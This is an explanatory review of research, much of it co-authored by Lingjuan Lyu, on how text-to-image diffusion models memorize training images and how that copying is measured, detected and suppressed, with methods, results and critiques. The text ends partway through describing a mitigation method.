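# Lingjuan Lyu's research on diffusion models that reproduce training images

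## What memorization is, how it is measured, and which papers are Lyu's

Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, generate an image by starting from random noise and removing predicted noise step by step. They learn from millions of pictures, and most of the images they generate do not closely match any one of them. Occasionally, however, a model generates a near-copy of a single training picture, a tendency usually called memorization. Lingjuan Lyu, who leads privacy research at Sony AI, has co-authored papers on detecting such copies, on suppressing them, and on using them as evidence that someone trained a model on a dataset without permission.

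In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a near-copy of the portrait from her Wikipedia page. The pixel distance between the two pictures was 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG produces a distance of about 0.02. The portrait's licence allows reuse only with credit, which the generated copy does not include.

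Memorization is mainly a legal problem for the companies that own the models. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the first of Lyu's papers discussed here, gives the example of Midjourney, which banned prompts containing "Afghan" to keep users from recreating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. The model still produced the photograph despite the ban. Copies can also circulate without payment or credit to the picture's owner, and the users who generated them may not know that they are copies. If the picture shows a private person, copies may also violate that person's privacy.

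Memorization is a narrower term than resemblance to something in the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a recognizable one, but they did not count it as memorized because no training photograph came close to it pixel for pixel. Researchers distinguish verbatim memorization, where the output is a near-exact copy of a training image, from template memorization, where the output keeps the training image's composition but varies colours, style or details.

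### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training begins with a clean image $x_0$. The training program picks a time step $t$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image is left at the last step. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction.

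Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, and subtracting the prediction gives a rough guess at the finished picture. If $a$ stands for the weight on the image in the formula above (the first square root) and $b$ for the weight on the noise (the second), the guess is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{a}$$

The sampler, the procedure that runs these steps, then mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before and repeats the process. The Stable Diffusion experiments described here typically use 50 steps. A different random start (or "seed") normally leads to a different picture.

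A text prompt enters through classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$

Here $e_p$ is the prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers, $e_\emptyset$ is the same encoding for an empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance strength. With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect. With $s = 1$ the result is just the prediction made with the prompt, and larger values push the picture further towards the text. The difference in brackets is the text-conditional noise prediction. Wen and colleagues noticed that with a memorized prompt, the generation converges on the same picture whatever the random seed. Their method detects memorization from the size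 of the difference in brackets.

### How many copies researchers extracted

Carlini and colleagues carried out an early large search for copied training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated training images, where they expected to find copying, and used each image's caption as a prompt to generate 500 pictures, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 pictures for a prompt were near-identical to one another, they flagged the group as a probable copy. They then compared the flagged pictures with the real training images.

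The comparison confirmed 94 copies within a pixel distance of 0.15, and checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye added 13 more, making 107. That is about one prompt in 3,300, but it isn't a rate for ordinary use. The search favoured heavily duplicated images and their own captions, which raises the figure, while the strict pixel distance misses altered copies, which lowers it. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, and about 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse.

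Imagen, a larger model, reproduced training images at a higher rate than Stable Diffusion. Carlini and colleagues identified 23 memorized images using the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a search limited to the top 1,000 prompts should find proportionally more. But Imagen also did so more often in a separate test on unusual images, reproducing 3 of 500 outliers that had no duplicates in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The team also trained 16 small models on halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny pictures, and generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the collection.

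In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1,200 of the resulting pictures (1.2%) scored as likely copies. The search covered only about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the set, so it will have missed some copies. It also flagged some pictures that merely had simple textures. The test counted partial copies of objects, a much looser standard than the one used to reach the figure of 107.

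### Why some pictures and not others

Duplication is the most obvious cause, because the model trains more often on a picture that appears hundreds of times in the training set. Most of the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, though this is partly because they searched among duplicated images. Imagen's three outliers also show that a picture can be memorized without any duplicates.

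Captions matter about as much as image duplication. In a subset of LAION, the public collection of web images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion, Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 clusters of at least 250 near-identical pictures each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced some of these pictures, but only from clusters whose captions were also similar.

They then tested this directly by training models further on small datasets. When they repeated the same images with the same captions, copying rose with the number of repeats. When they instead drew each repeated image's caption from a set of 20, copying fell as the repeats increased. Their explanation is that a caption works like a key to the model's memory, and that it works better when the picture is always repeated with that caption than when the picture has many captions.

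The remaining cause is very specific prompts, and the same explanation covers them. In another experiment, copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own machine-written description. Unique captions made of six random tokens (words or pieces of words) led to a level in between. So copying is highest when the caption both singles out the picture and relates to its content. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), from the University of Sydney, adopt the same list of causes in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* and design a countermeasure for each.

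### Webster's memorized prompts

To test a detector or a countermeasure, researchers need prompts that they know will produce copies. Most later work takes these prompts from *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023). Webster noticed that memorized pictures are recognizable after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still blurry. To save compute, Webster therefore scored the captions of the 2 million most duplicated LAION images by running the network once per caption, then generated and checked pictures only for the most suspicious captions.

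The checks yielded three types of copy:

- **Matching.** The prompt produces the very picture that it captioned in the training set. Webster required a small pixel error for at least one of several seeds and removed false alarms by hand.
- **Retrieval.** The output copies a training picture that belongs to some other caption, and only a search through the dataset reveals it.
- **Template.** The output copies a training picture except in certain regions. A typical case is an online shop's photograph of a furnished room that exists in many versions with different carpets. Webster masked out the carpet and compared the rest.

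Matching and retrieval copies are both verbatim memorization. Webster's counts for several models were as follows.

| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Matching | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Deep Image Floyd | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Realistic Vision (adapted from Stable Diffusion 1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |

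Webster searched some models in the table more thoroughly than others. For Midjourney, Webster tried only about 100 prompts by hand, all of them already known to work on Stable Diffusion. Even so, the two deduplicated models show that removing duplicates nearly eliminated verbatim copies but left a good share of the template copies. Webster's explanation is that deduplication does not count photographs of the same room with different carpets as duplicates, so they stay in the training set and the model trains on the same room repeatedly.

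Wen and colleagues used this collection, as did Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, Lyu's other paper on detection and suppression. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) still uses it, but notes that some links to the original pictures no longer work and that Webster's labels hold for Webster's settings and may not carry over to others. It therefore relabels the prompts for each model, counting a prompt as memorized if at least one of 20 generated images closely matches its training picture.

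### Four measures

Two of the usual measures ask whether a picture is a copy, and the other two ask whether the pictures are still any good.

The SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) score comes from a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The score for two pictures is the dot product of their lists, which is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher score means a closer match. Since the score depends on learned features rather than individual pixels, it tolerates changes such as a shift in colour, which makes it suitable for template memorization.

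There is no agreed cut-off. Somepalli and colleagues treat a score above 0.5 as a likely copy of at least part of a training image, and Chen and colleagues do the same for LAION. Wen and colleagues selected their memorized prompts with a cut-off of 0.7, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses the same value. A picture that scores 0.6 therefore counts as a copy in some of these papers but not in others, so their percentages cannot be compared without checking which cut-off each paper used.

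nL2 is a pixel measure, and Carlini and colleagues devised it because plain pixel distance failed on CIFAR-10. Pictures of blue sky are all close to one another. One generated sky lay only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were just as near, so it was no copy of any of them. A real copy lay slightly further from its original, at 0.07, while almost everything else in the training set was more than 0.2 away. What gives a copy away is that one training picture is much closer than the rest. So nL2 divides the distance to the nearest training image by the average distance to a set of near neighbours:

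$$\text{nL2} = \frac{\ell_2(\hat{x}, n)}{\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in S} \ell_2(\hat{x}, z)}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the generated image, $n$ is its nearest training image, and $S$ is the set of its $k = 50$ nearest training images. The scaling constant $\alpha$ is 0.5. Chen and colleagues count a generated CIFAR-10 image as a copy if its nL2 is below 1.4.

As an invented example, suppose the 50 neighbours lie at an average distance of 10. If the nearest one is at distance 3, nL2 is 3 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.6, which is below 1.4, so the picture counts as a copy. If the nearest one is at distance 9, nL2 is 9 / 5 = 1.8, and the picture does not count as a copy. With a cut-off of 1.4, a picture counts as a copy when the nearest image is less than 70% as far away as the average neighbour. The choice of cut-off also affects how many copies are found. For an unmodified CIFAR-10 model, Chen and colleagues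 found 0.93% of the generated pictures below 1.4 and 5.78% below 1.6.

Papers also differ in how they summarize the similarity scores for a batch of pictures. An average would hide a handful of copies among thousands of original pictures. Somepalli and colleagues report the 95th percentile, the level that only the top 5% of scores exceed. Chen and colleagues also report the highest score, since a few extreme copies could score above the 95th percentile without changing it.

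FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures the quality and variety of generated pictures together. A standard image-recognition network extracts features from a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, and FID is the statistical distance between the two sets of features. A lower FID is better. FID cannot detect copies and can be misleading. Somepalli and colleagues suggest that it may be lowest when a model has memorized its dataset perfectly. A method that suppresses copying could therefore make FID slightly worse without making any individual picture worse.

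The CLIP score uses a network trained to align images with text to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. It also fails to detect copying. The makers of LAION kept only pictures that matched their captions well by CLIP's standard, so a model that answers a training caption with the original picture should score well. The papers therefore report the CLIP score next to a measure of copying and look for methods that reduce copying without making pictures match their prompts much less well.

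### Lyu's post and her part in the papers

Lyu's web page lists her current post as Global Head of Computer Vision and Privacy-preserving Machine Learning at Sony. Sony AI's staff profile, *Lingjuan Lyu*, and its July 2025 interview, *Sights on AI*, list a narrower title, head of the Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning team. The wider title is probably current, since her page mentions news later than the interview. She took her doctorate at the University of Melbourne. Before joining Sony, she led a team at the Chinese company Ant Group that worked on federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place.

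Lyu had different roles in the two papers on detection and suppression. She is the corresponding author of the paper by Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2024). Its first two authors, Yuxin Wen of the University of Maryland and Yuchen Liu of Zhejiang University, did the work as interns at Sony AI, and the remaining author, Chen Chen, was on the Sony AI staff. The paper by Ren and colleagues (ECCV 2024) is a Michigan State University project. Lyu is fifth of its seven authors and the only one from outside that university. The ICLR paper can fairly be called Sony AI work under her lead, and the ECCV paper a collaboration that she joined, though the author lists don't show who thought of which method.

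*Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2024) is by Chen Chen, Daochang Liu and Chang Xu, all of the University of Sydney, not by Lyu. It is easy to misattribute because it addresses the same problem in the same year, and the ICLR paper also lists a Chen Chen. The shared name is weak evidence, because Lyu's dblp bibliography includes a 2025 paper with two different co-authors called Chen Chen. That bibliography lists the ICLR and ECCV papers but not the Sydney one.

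## How Lyu's papers detect a memorized prompt

With ordinary prompts, the random starting noise strongly influences the picture. If the noise stays the same while the prompt changes, Stable Diffusion tends to produce pictures with similar layouts and colours. A memorized prompt leads to the same picture whatever the noise, so Wen and colleagues reasoned that it must influence the generation unusually strongly, and that they could measure this influence directly.

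### Measuring the push from the prompt

The push is the text-conditional noise prediction, the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. It is a long list of numbers. The metric takes its overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) and averages it over the denoising steps:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

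$T$ is the number of steps included. It can be as low as one, so the metric can detect a memorized prompt before the model finishes the image. Guidance already computes both noise predictions in this formula at every step, so the metric adds almost no computation.

The model's owner flags a prompt when $d$ is above a chosen threshold. At one point the paper instead describes flagging prompts whose metric "falls beneath" the threshold. This must be a slip, since the whole argument is that memorized prompts have larger values.

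For the test, Wen and colleagues used 500 of Webster's memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, along with 2,000 prompts they assumed were not memorized. The second group had 500 each of LAION captions, captions from the photo collection COCO, user prompts from the website Lexica.art, and random strings.

The papers report two figures for each detector. The first is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of memorized prompts caught against the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is the share of memorized prompts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. This figure matters because a detector can have a good AUC and still do badly at the strict thresholds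 a model owner would want.

Wen and colleagues compared their method with Carlini and colleagues', which checks whether the same prompt produces near-identical pictures. They ran this check with pixel distance and also with SSCD, and it was considerably stronger with SSCD.

| Method | Pictures per prompt | Steps | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-conditional noise prediction | 1 | First | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
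| Text-conditional noise prediction | 1 | First 10 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| Text-conditional noise prediction | 4 | First | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Text-conditional noise prediction | 32 | First 10 | 0.999 | 98.8% | 15.0 |
| Comparing finished pictures, SSCD | 16 | All 50 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |
| Comparing finished pictures, pixels | 16 | All 50 | 0.676 | 27.1% | 40.7 |

One step on one picture therefore beats a comparison of 16 finished pictures, in about a two-hundredth of the time.

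Memorized prompts are rare in ordinary use, so even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If, hypothetically, 1 prompt in 1,000 were memorized, then out of 100,000 prompts the one-step detector would catch 76 of the 100 memorized ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only about 7% of its alarms would be right. That may be acceptable if an alarm only switches on one of the remedies in the same paper, but not if it makes the service refuse the prompt.

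The figures also depend on Webster's labels for the 500 "memorized" prompts, and some of those labels are doubtful. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* reports that the released list for Stable Diffusion 1 includes 155 prompts for which Webster's original evaluation identified no copy. If Wen and colleagues used that list, a detector that caught 98.8% of it must have flagged at least 149 of the 155. Perhaps those prompts do yield copies that Webster missed. Wen and colleagues describe all 500 prompts as giving an SSCD score above 0.7. But when *How Diffusion Models Memorize* relabelled the 446 prompts whose paired images were still available, only 135 produced even one image that matched its paired image that closely. That count excludes copies of other training images. A high value of $d$ is therefore better evidence that the model has overlearned a prompt than that a particular output is a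 near-exact copy.

### Finding the words responsible

Knowing that a prompt is memorized doesn't tell the user what to change. Researchers had previously looked for trigger tokens by hand or by trying out combinations of words, which is slow for a long prompt. Wen and colleagues get a score for every token from the same metric:

$$SS_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_{e^i}\,\mathcal{L}(x_t, e)\big\|_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x_t, e) = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big\|_2$$

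Here $e^i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ in the encoded prompt. The gradient $\nabla_{e^i}\mathcal{L}$ measures how much a slight change in those numbers would change the size of the push. The larger a token's gradient, the more that token affects the size of the push.

In the paper's examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens largely removed the copying, while changing lower-scoring tokens did not, even when that meant deleting the artist's name. Some triggers were symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person would be unlikely to suspect. Wen and colleagues show only examples, though, and give no success rate over the 500 prompts.

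### Where the attention goes

Wen and colleagues' metric uses only the network's outputs. Ren and colleagues looked inside the network at cross-attention, which determines how much each prompt token influences each part of the image. Stable Diffusion has 16 cross-attention layers. In each layer, the attention weights from any image position to the tokens add up to 100%.

These tokens include some that the text encoder adds to the prompt, with a beginning token before it and an end token and padding after it. The encoder works from left to right, so the beginning token contains nothing about the prompt, while the end token and padding carry the meaning of the whole prompt. Ren and colleagues call the end token and padding summary tokens.

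To measure how widely attention spreads, they use entropy:

$$E_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i \log \bar{a}_i$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the average share of attention that token $i$ receives at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Entropy is zero when one token gets everything and highest when all tokens get equal shares.

Late in generation, attention has higher entropy for memorized prompts than for ordinary ones. This is unexpected because memorized prompts concentrate attention on a few trigger tokens, which should lower entropy. But ordinary prompts concentrate attention even more, on the beginning token, which has no content. With ordinary prompts, that token receives over 80% of the attention on average at every step, and its share grows as the picture nears completion. Ren and colleagues suggest that once the main content is in place, the network is mostly removing noise and needs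 little from the text. With a memorized prompt, the trigger tokens keep drawing attention away from the beginning token.

In an invented example with four tokens, the first of them the beginning token, an ordinary prompt might have attention weights of (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), which give an entropy of about 0.59. A memorized prompt might have weights of (0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10), which give about 1.09. The memorized prompt's entropy is nearly twice as high, even though a single trigger token gets 60% of the attention.

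The order can reverse early in generation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary prompts start with higher entropy than memorized ones, apparently because the network has to draw meaning from many different words in an ordinary prompt but only from the triggers in a memorized one. In version 2.0, memorized prompts have the higher entropy from early on.

The model's attention also varies with the type of copy. It attends more to the summary tokens for matching prompts, which reproduce their own paired image, and more to the prompt's own words for retrieval and template prompts. Ren and colleagues attribute this difference to the captions. Matching prompts are all different, so a summary of the whole sentence identifies the picture best. Groups of template prompts share a sentence pattern, and the model overlearns the shared words and ignores the rest.

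Ren and colleagues also tested whether the high-attention tokens produce the copy. They generated a picture, then repeated the generation with the same noise while masking more and more tokens, starting with those that received the least attention. Ordinary pictures changed quickly, while memorized ones hardly changed even with 60% of the tokens masked, then changed sharply once the masking passed 90% and reached the triggers. This is stronger support than the entropy curves alone because the experiment altered the tokens instead of only observing them.

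### Two detectors based on attention

Ren and colleagues built two detectors from these findings. The first adds the average entropy over the last fifth of the steps to the average change in the summary tokens' entropy since the first step. It reached an AUC of 0.9998 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.978 on version 2.0. A minus sign would fit the paper's argument better than the plus sign in the formula. Ren and colleagues report that the summary tokens lose attention faster with ordinary prompts, so the second term should be larger for those prompts and counteract the first.

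The first detector needs a nearly complete generation, but the second needs only the first step. At that step, entropy averaged over all 16 layers separates memorized prompts from others poorly, but the separation is already clear in layers 4 and 15 of version 1.4 and layers 3 and 4 of version 2.0. Ren and colleagues therefore use the entropy of layer 4 alone. This gave an AUC of 0.993 on version 1.4 and 0.997 on version 2.0. On both versions, it caught about 98% of memorized prompts at a 3% false alarm rate, a looser standard than the 1% that Wen and colleagues used. It took 0.12 seconds per prompt on version 1.4, compared with 0.13 for the one-step version of Wen and colleagues' metric on the same hardware.

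These results did not hold up well when Jeon, Kim and No (2024) repeated the comparison in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, using both detectors as baselines for their own. Ren and colleagues had used 500 ordinary prompts written by GPT-4. Jeon and colleagues also used 500, but mixed GPT-4's prompts with COCO captions, user prompts from Lexica and captions of video-game creatures. The table gives the AUC with one picture and one step.

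| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer entropy | GPT-4 only | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Text-conditional noise prediction | GPT-4 only | 0.966 | 0.922 |
| Single-layer entropy | Mixed | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| Text-conditional noise prediction | Mixed | 0.976 | 0.948 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the gap was much wider. Single-layer entropy detected 12% of memorized prompts on version 1.4 and none on version 2.0, while the text-conditional noise prediction detected 90% and 74%. The attention-entropy score that uses all 50 steps did even worse on version 1.4, with an AUC of about 0.6.

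The two tests differ most visibly in their choice of ordinary prompts, but a difference in how the second team implemented the detector could also explain the different results. Attention entropy may well vary with a prompt's length and style as well as with memorization. If so, 500 prompts from a single chatbot would be unusually easy to tell apart from web captions, and a layer chosen using such prompts would suit them best. Until someone settles this, the metric of Wen and colleagues has better support.

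### Why the signal appears

Wen and colleagues found their signal by observation and gave an intuitive reason for it. Later work derives it mathematically. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* starts from the network's rough guess at the finished picture. At the first step the input is almost pure noise. With an empty prompt the network has nothing to go on, so its best guess is close to $\mu$, the average of all the training pictures. With a memorized prompt, its guess is already close to the training picture $x^\star$. Guidance with strength $s$ then amplifies the difference:

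$$\hat{x}_0 \approx \mu + s\,(x^\star - \mu)$$

At the usual strength of 7.5, the combined guess moves from the average towards the training picture and goes far past it. The sampler mixes this guess into the next input, which both predictions share. The prediction with the empty prompt therefore also starts to move towards the training picture, even though it never receives the memorized prompt.

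The gap between the two guesses is the text-conditional noise prediction multiplied by $-b/a$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the image and the noise at a given step. So at any one step, ranking prompts by the size of the gap gives the same order as Wen and colleagues' metric. In experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the gap peaked early and then shrank for both memorized and ordinary prompts, but it stayed larger for the memorized ones over most of the run.

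So a small gap alone doesn't show whether a prompt is memorized. The two guesses may agree because neither is near a training picture, or because both have reached one. This would explain why extra steps stop helping. With one picture per prompt, Wen and colleagues caught 94.4% of memorized prompts using the first 10 steps and 93.4% using all 50. The derivation assumes a network that makes the best possible predictions, which real networks only approximate.

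Jeon and colleagues derive the same signal from the shape of the probability landscape. A trained model in effect assigns a probability to every possible picture. The landscape has a broad hill covering many pictures if the model has learned a general idea, such as dogs on grass, and a narrow spike if it has memorized one picture. The noise prediction gives the slope of this landscape on a logarithmic scale, up to a factor that depends on the step, so the text-conditional noise prediction compares the slope with the prompt to the slope without it.

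For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same centre and aligned axes, they show that the expected squared size of the difference is

$$\sum_i \frac{(k_i - k_{i,c})^2}{k_{i,c}}$$

where $k_i$ is the sharpness of the landscape in direction $i$ without the prompt (one divided by the variance) and $k_{i,c}$ is the sharpness with it. Take a single direction with a sharpness of 1 without the prompt. If the prompt raises it to 2, the result is 0.5. If the prompt raises it to 100, the result is about 98. A prompt that narrows the possibilities to almost one picture thus stands out enormously.

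The full formula has another term, which grows when the prompt moves the centre of the distribution without sharpening it. An ordinary prompt for something far from the average picture could, in principle, also score high. Real image distributions aren't Gaussian either, but Jeon and colleagues argue that the approximation is reasonable at high noise levels. They also checked the link between slope and sharpness on Stable Diffusion.

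Their theory also led to a better detector. It multiplies the difference in slopes by the difference in curvature, which exaggerates sharp directions. Using four pictures and one step on version 1.4, it caught 98.2% of memorized prompts with a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 94.4% for the original metric.

### Thresholds, partial copies and newer models

Neither metric has a natural cut-off. Wen and colleagues advise model owners to run their model on prompts known not to be memorized, then choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. Owners must repeat this for each model. Wen and colleagues list as a weakness that the resulting number is not a probability of memorization. The detectors don't need the training data, but they do need the network's noise predictions or attention weights, so outsiders cannot run them on closed services such as Midjourney.

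Partial copies of an image are harder to detect than whole ones. Wen and colleagues had already noticed that template prompts tend to have smaller values than matching prompts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in a later paper from the Sydney group, *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*. They generated 16 pictures from each of 300 memorized prompts and labelled every picture by hand as a whole copy, a partial copy or neither. At a 1% false alarm rate, Wen and colleagues' metric detected 93% of whole copies after one step but only 63% of partial ones. After 10 steps, it detected all the whole copies and 95% of the partial ones. Averaged over all 50 steps, it still detected every whole copy but only 56% of partial ones.

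They attribute the missed partial copies to the metric summing over the entire image, which lets variation in the uncopied area blur the signal. Their solution uses the end token, which normally gets almost no attention in the last step. Copied regions still attend to it strongly, so a map of that attention shows where the copying is. Weighting the metric by this map raised the 50-step catch rate for partial copies from 56% to 93%. But the map exists only once the image is finished, so the weighted metric can't give an early warning.

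Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, also argue that existing detectors miss partial copying. They add that it matters which part the model copies, because a copied background pattern is less harmful than a copied artwork. Their experiments test similarity scores between finished pictures, not the detectors of Wen and colleagues or Ren and colleagues. On 1,500 hand-labelled pictures, SSCD with its usual cut-offs correctly distinguished template copies from non-copies only 66% of the time. Its AUC on the same task was 0.992, so the score ranked the pictures well and the cut-offs were the main problem.

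They propose a measure that separates foreground from background and compares each with the training image. They found that one prompt often leads to several different training images, up to 17 in 20 generated pictures. A memorized prompt therefore doesn't always return the same picture, which qualifies Wen and colleagues' starting observation. This is a bigger problem for detectors that compare finished pictures than for the text-conditional noise prediction, which doesn't need the outputs to match.

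Di and colleagues also ran the 500 prompts through Stable Diffusion 3 and saw little copying. They caution that the newer model may have memorized other prompts, and note that nobody has published a collection of memorized prompts for newer models. The detection rates above therefore apply to Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, and it is unknown how well the same detectors work on later models.

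## How copying is suppressed and what it costs in image quality

Each of Lyu's two detection papers also proposes two ways to suppress copying, one used while the model generates an image (inference-time mitigation) and one used while it trains (training-time mitigation). The inference-time methods weaken or redirect the prompt's influence, so the image may match the prompt less well.

### Changing the encoded prompt

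Wen and colleagues suppress copying by reducing the signal they use to detect it, the size of the text-conditional noise prediction. Their program keeps the user's words but alters the numbers that encode them. It repeatedly computes the signal at the first denoising step and makes a small change to the encoding, calculated to reduce the signal. It stops when the signal reaches a chosen target or after 10 rounds, then generates the picture from the altered encoding. Adjusting the encoding for the first step is enough, because the signal then stays smaller in later steps too.

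The target keeps the encoding close to its original meaning. If the program reduced the signal to zero, the prompt would have no effect at that step. The adjustment takes up to 6 seconds and extra graphics memory, but a model owner can apply it only to prompts the detector flags.

Lowering the target suppresses more copying but preserves less of the prompt. Wen and colleagues tried targets from 1 to 5 on Stable Diffusion models that they had trained further on 120,000 pictures plus 200 LAION pictures repeated 200 times each. At similar levels of copying, their method kept a better CLIP score than adding random tokens to the prompt, the strongest remedy from Somepalli and colleagues.

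Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, used the same set-up and measured the trade-off. With a target of 3, the average SSCD score fell only from 0.551 to 0.515, and the CLIP score barely changed. With a target of 1, SSCD fell to 0.281 and the CLIP score from 0.3105 to 0.3050, while FID rose from 106 to 136. Yet Wen and colleagues used a target of 3 for their example pictures, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) adopts it as the method's optimal setting. Testing only this target may make the method look weaker than it is.

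### Redirecting attention

Ren and colleagues intervene in cross-attention. For each token, the network computes a raw score, called a logit. It then converts the logits into shares of attention by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The remedy changes the logits before this conversion:

$$(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_N) \;\rightarrow\; (C s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_{N-S}, -\infty, \ldots, -\infty)$$

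The last $S$ tokens are the summary tokens, and setting their logits to minus infinity removes all attention from them. The first token is the beginning token, which carries no content. Multiplying its logit by a factor $C$ above 1 shifts attention to it from the prompt's words.

In an invented example, the summary tokens are already masked, and the beginning token, a trigger and an ordinary word have logits of 4, 3 and 1. Their shares of attention are 71%, 26% and 4%. With $C = 1.25$ the shares become 87%, 12% and 2%, and with $C = 2$ the two words together get less than 1%. Ren and colleagues point out that the tokens with the most attention lose the most, which is true in percentage points. But the factor reduces attention to every word by the same fraction and doesn't target the trigger, which still gets about seven times as much attention as the ordinary word.

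With $C$ between 1.1 and 1.25, the average similarity to the training image fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3 on Webster's prompts. Either masking or rescaling alone left some copies. Raising $C$ to 2 prevented the copying but could lose part of the prompt's meaning, such as the identity of a named celebrity.

Jain and colleagues confirmed that the method works well on Webster's prompts, where it reduced average SSCD from 0.551 to 0.254 and the CLIP score only from 0.3144 to 0.3110. It did much worse on a model that they had trained further on just 10,000 pictures, where it reduced the 95th percentile of SSCD only from 0.650 to 0.603, compared with 0.385 for Wen and colleagues' method. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, which led to overfitting without trigger tokens for the method to weaken.

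Ren and colleagues measured no slowdown from their method and found Wen and colleagues' method 20% slower than theirs. But Jain and colleagues measured 2.08 seconds per image with Ren's method, 2.86 with Wen's, and 1.26 with neither. A mask and one multiplication should add almost no time, so the slowdown Jain and colleagues measured for Ren's method probably comes from the implementation.

### Skipping suspect pictures during training

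Both teams also use their signals as filters during training. Wen and colleagues compute the text-conditional noise prediction for each training picture and skip it in that round if the value exceeds a threshold. They reason that a picture with a high value has already affected the model, so skipping it should do little harm. The filter requires an extra prediction with an empty prompt, which normal training doesn't need, and this lengthened a run from about 9 hours to 10.

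Ren and colleagues skip pictures whose attention entropy is too high. This check needs no extra prediction, and they measured no added training time. Because entropy changes as denoising proceeds, they set a separate threshold for each step. In their comparison, both filters cut similarity to about 0.2 with a negligible effect on the CLIP score.

These are good results, but both teams got them by further training a finished model on a small set of deliberately repeated pictures. Neither team trained a large model from scratch with its filter. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, object that such filters rely on guesses about which pictures will become memorized and may also suppress rare but harmless subjects. Many developers also start from a model that someone else has trained, so they cannot use a filter during its original training.

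### Steering away from the nearest training image

Anti-Memorization Guidance (AMG), the Sydney group's method, compares the unfinished picture with the training data. At each denoising step, it does the following:

1. It computes the model's rough guess at the finished picture.
2. It searches the training data for the most similar picture.
3. It measures the similarity, $\sigma_t$, using SSCD or nL2.
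4. If $\sigma_t$ is above a threshold $\lambda_t$, it adds three corrections to the noise prediction. Otherwise it leaves the step alone.

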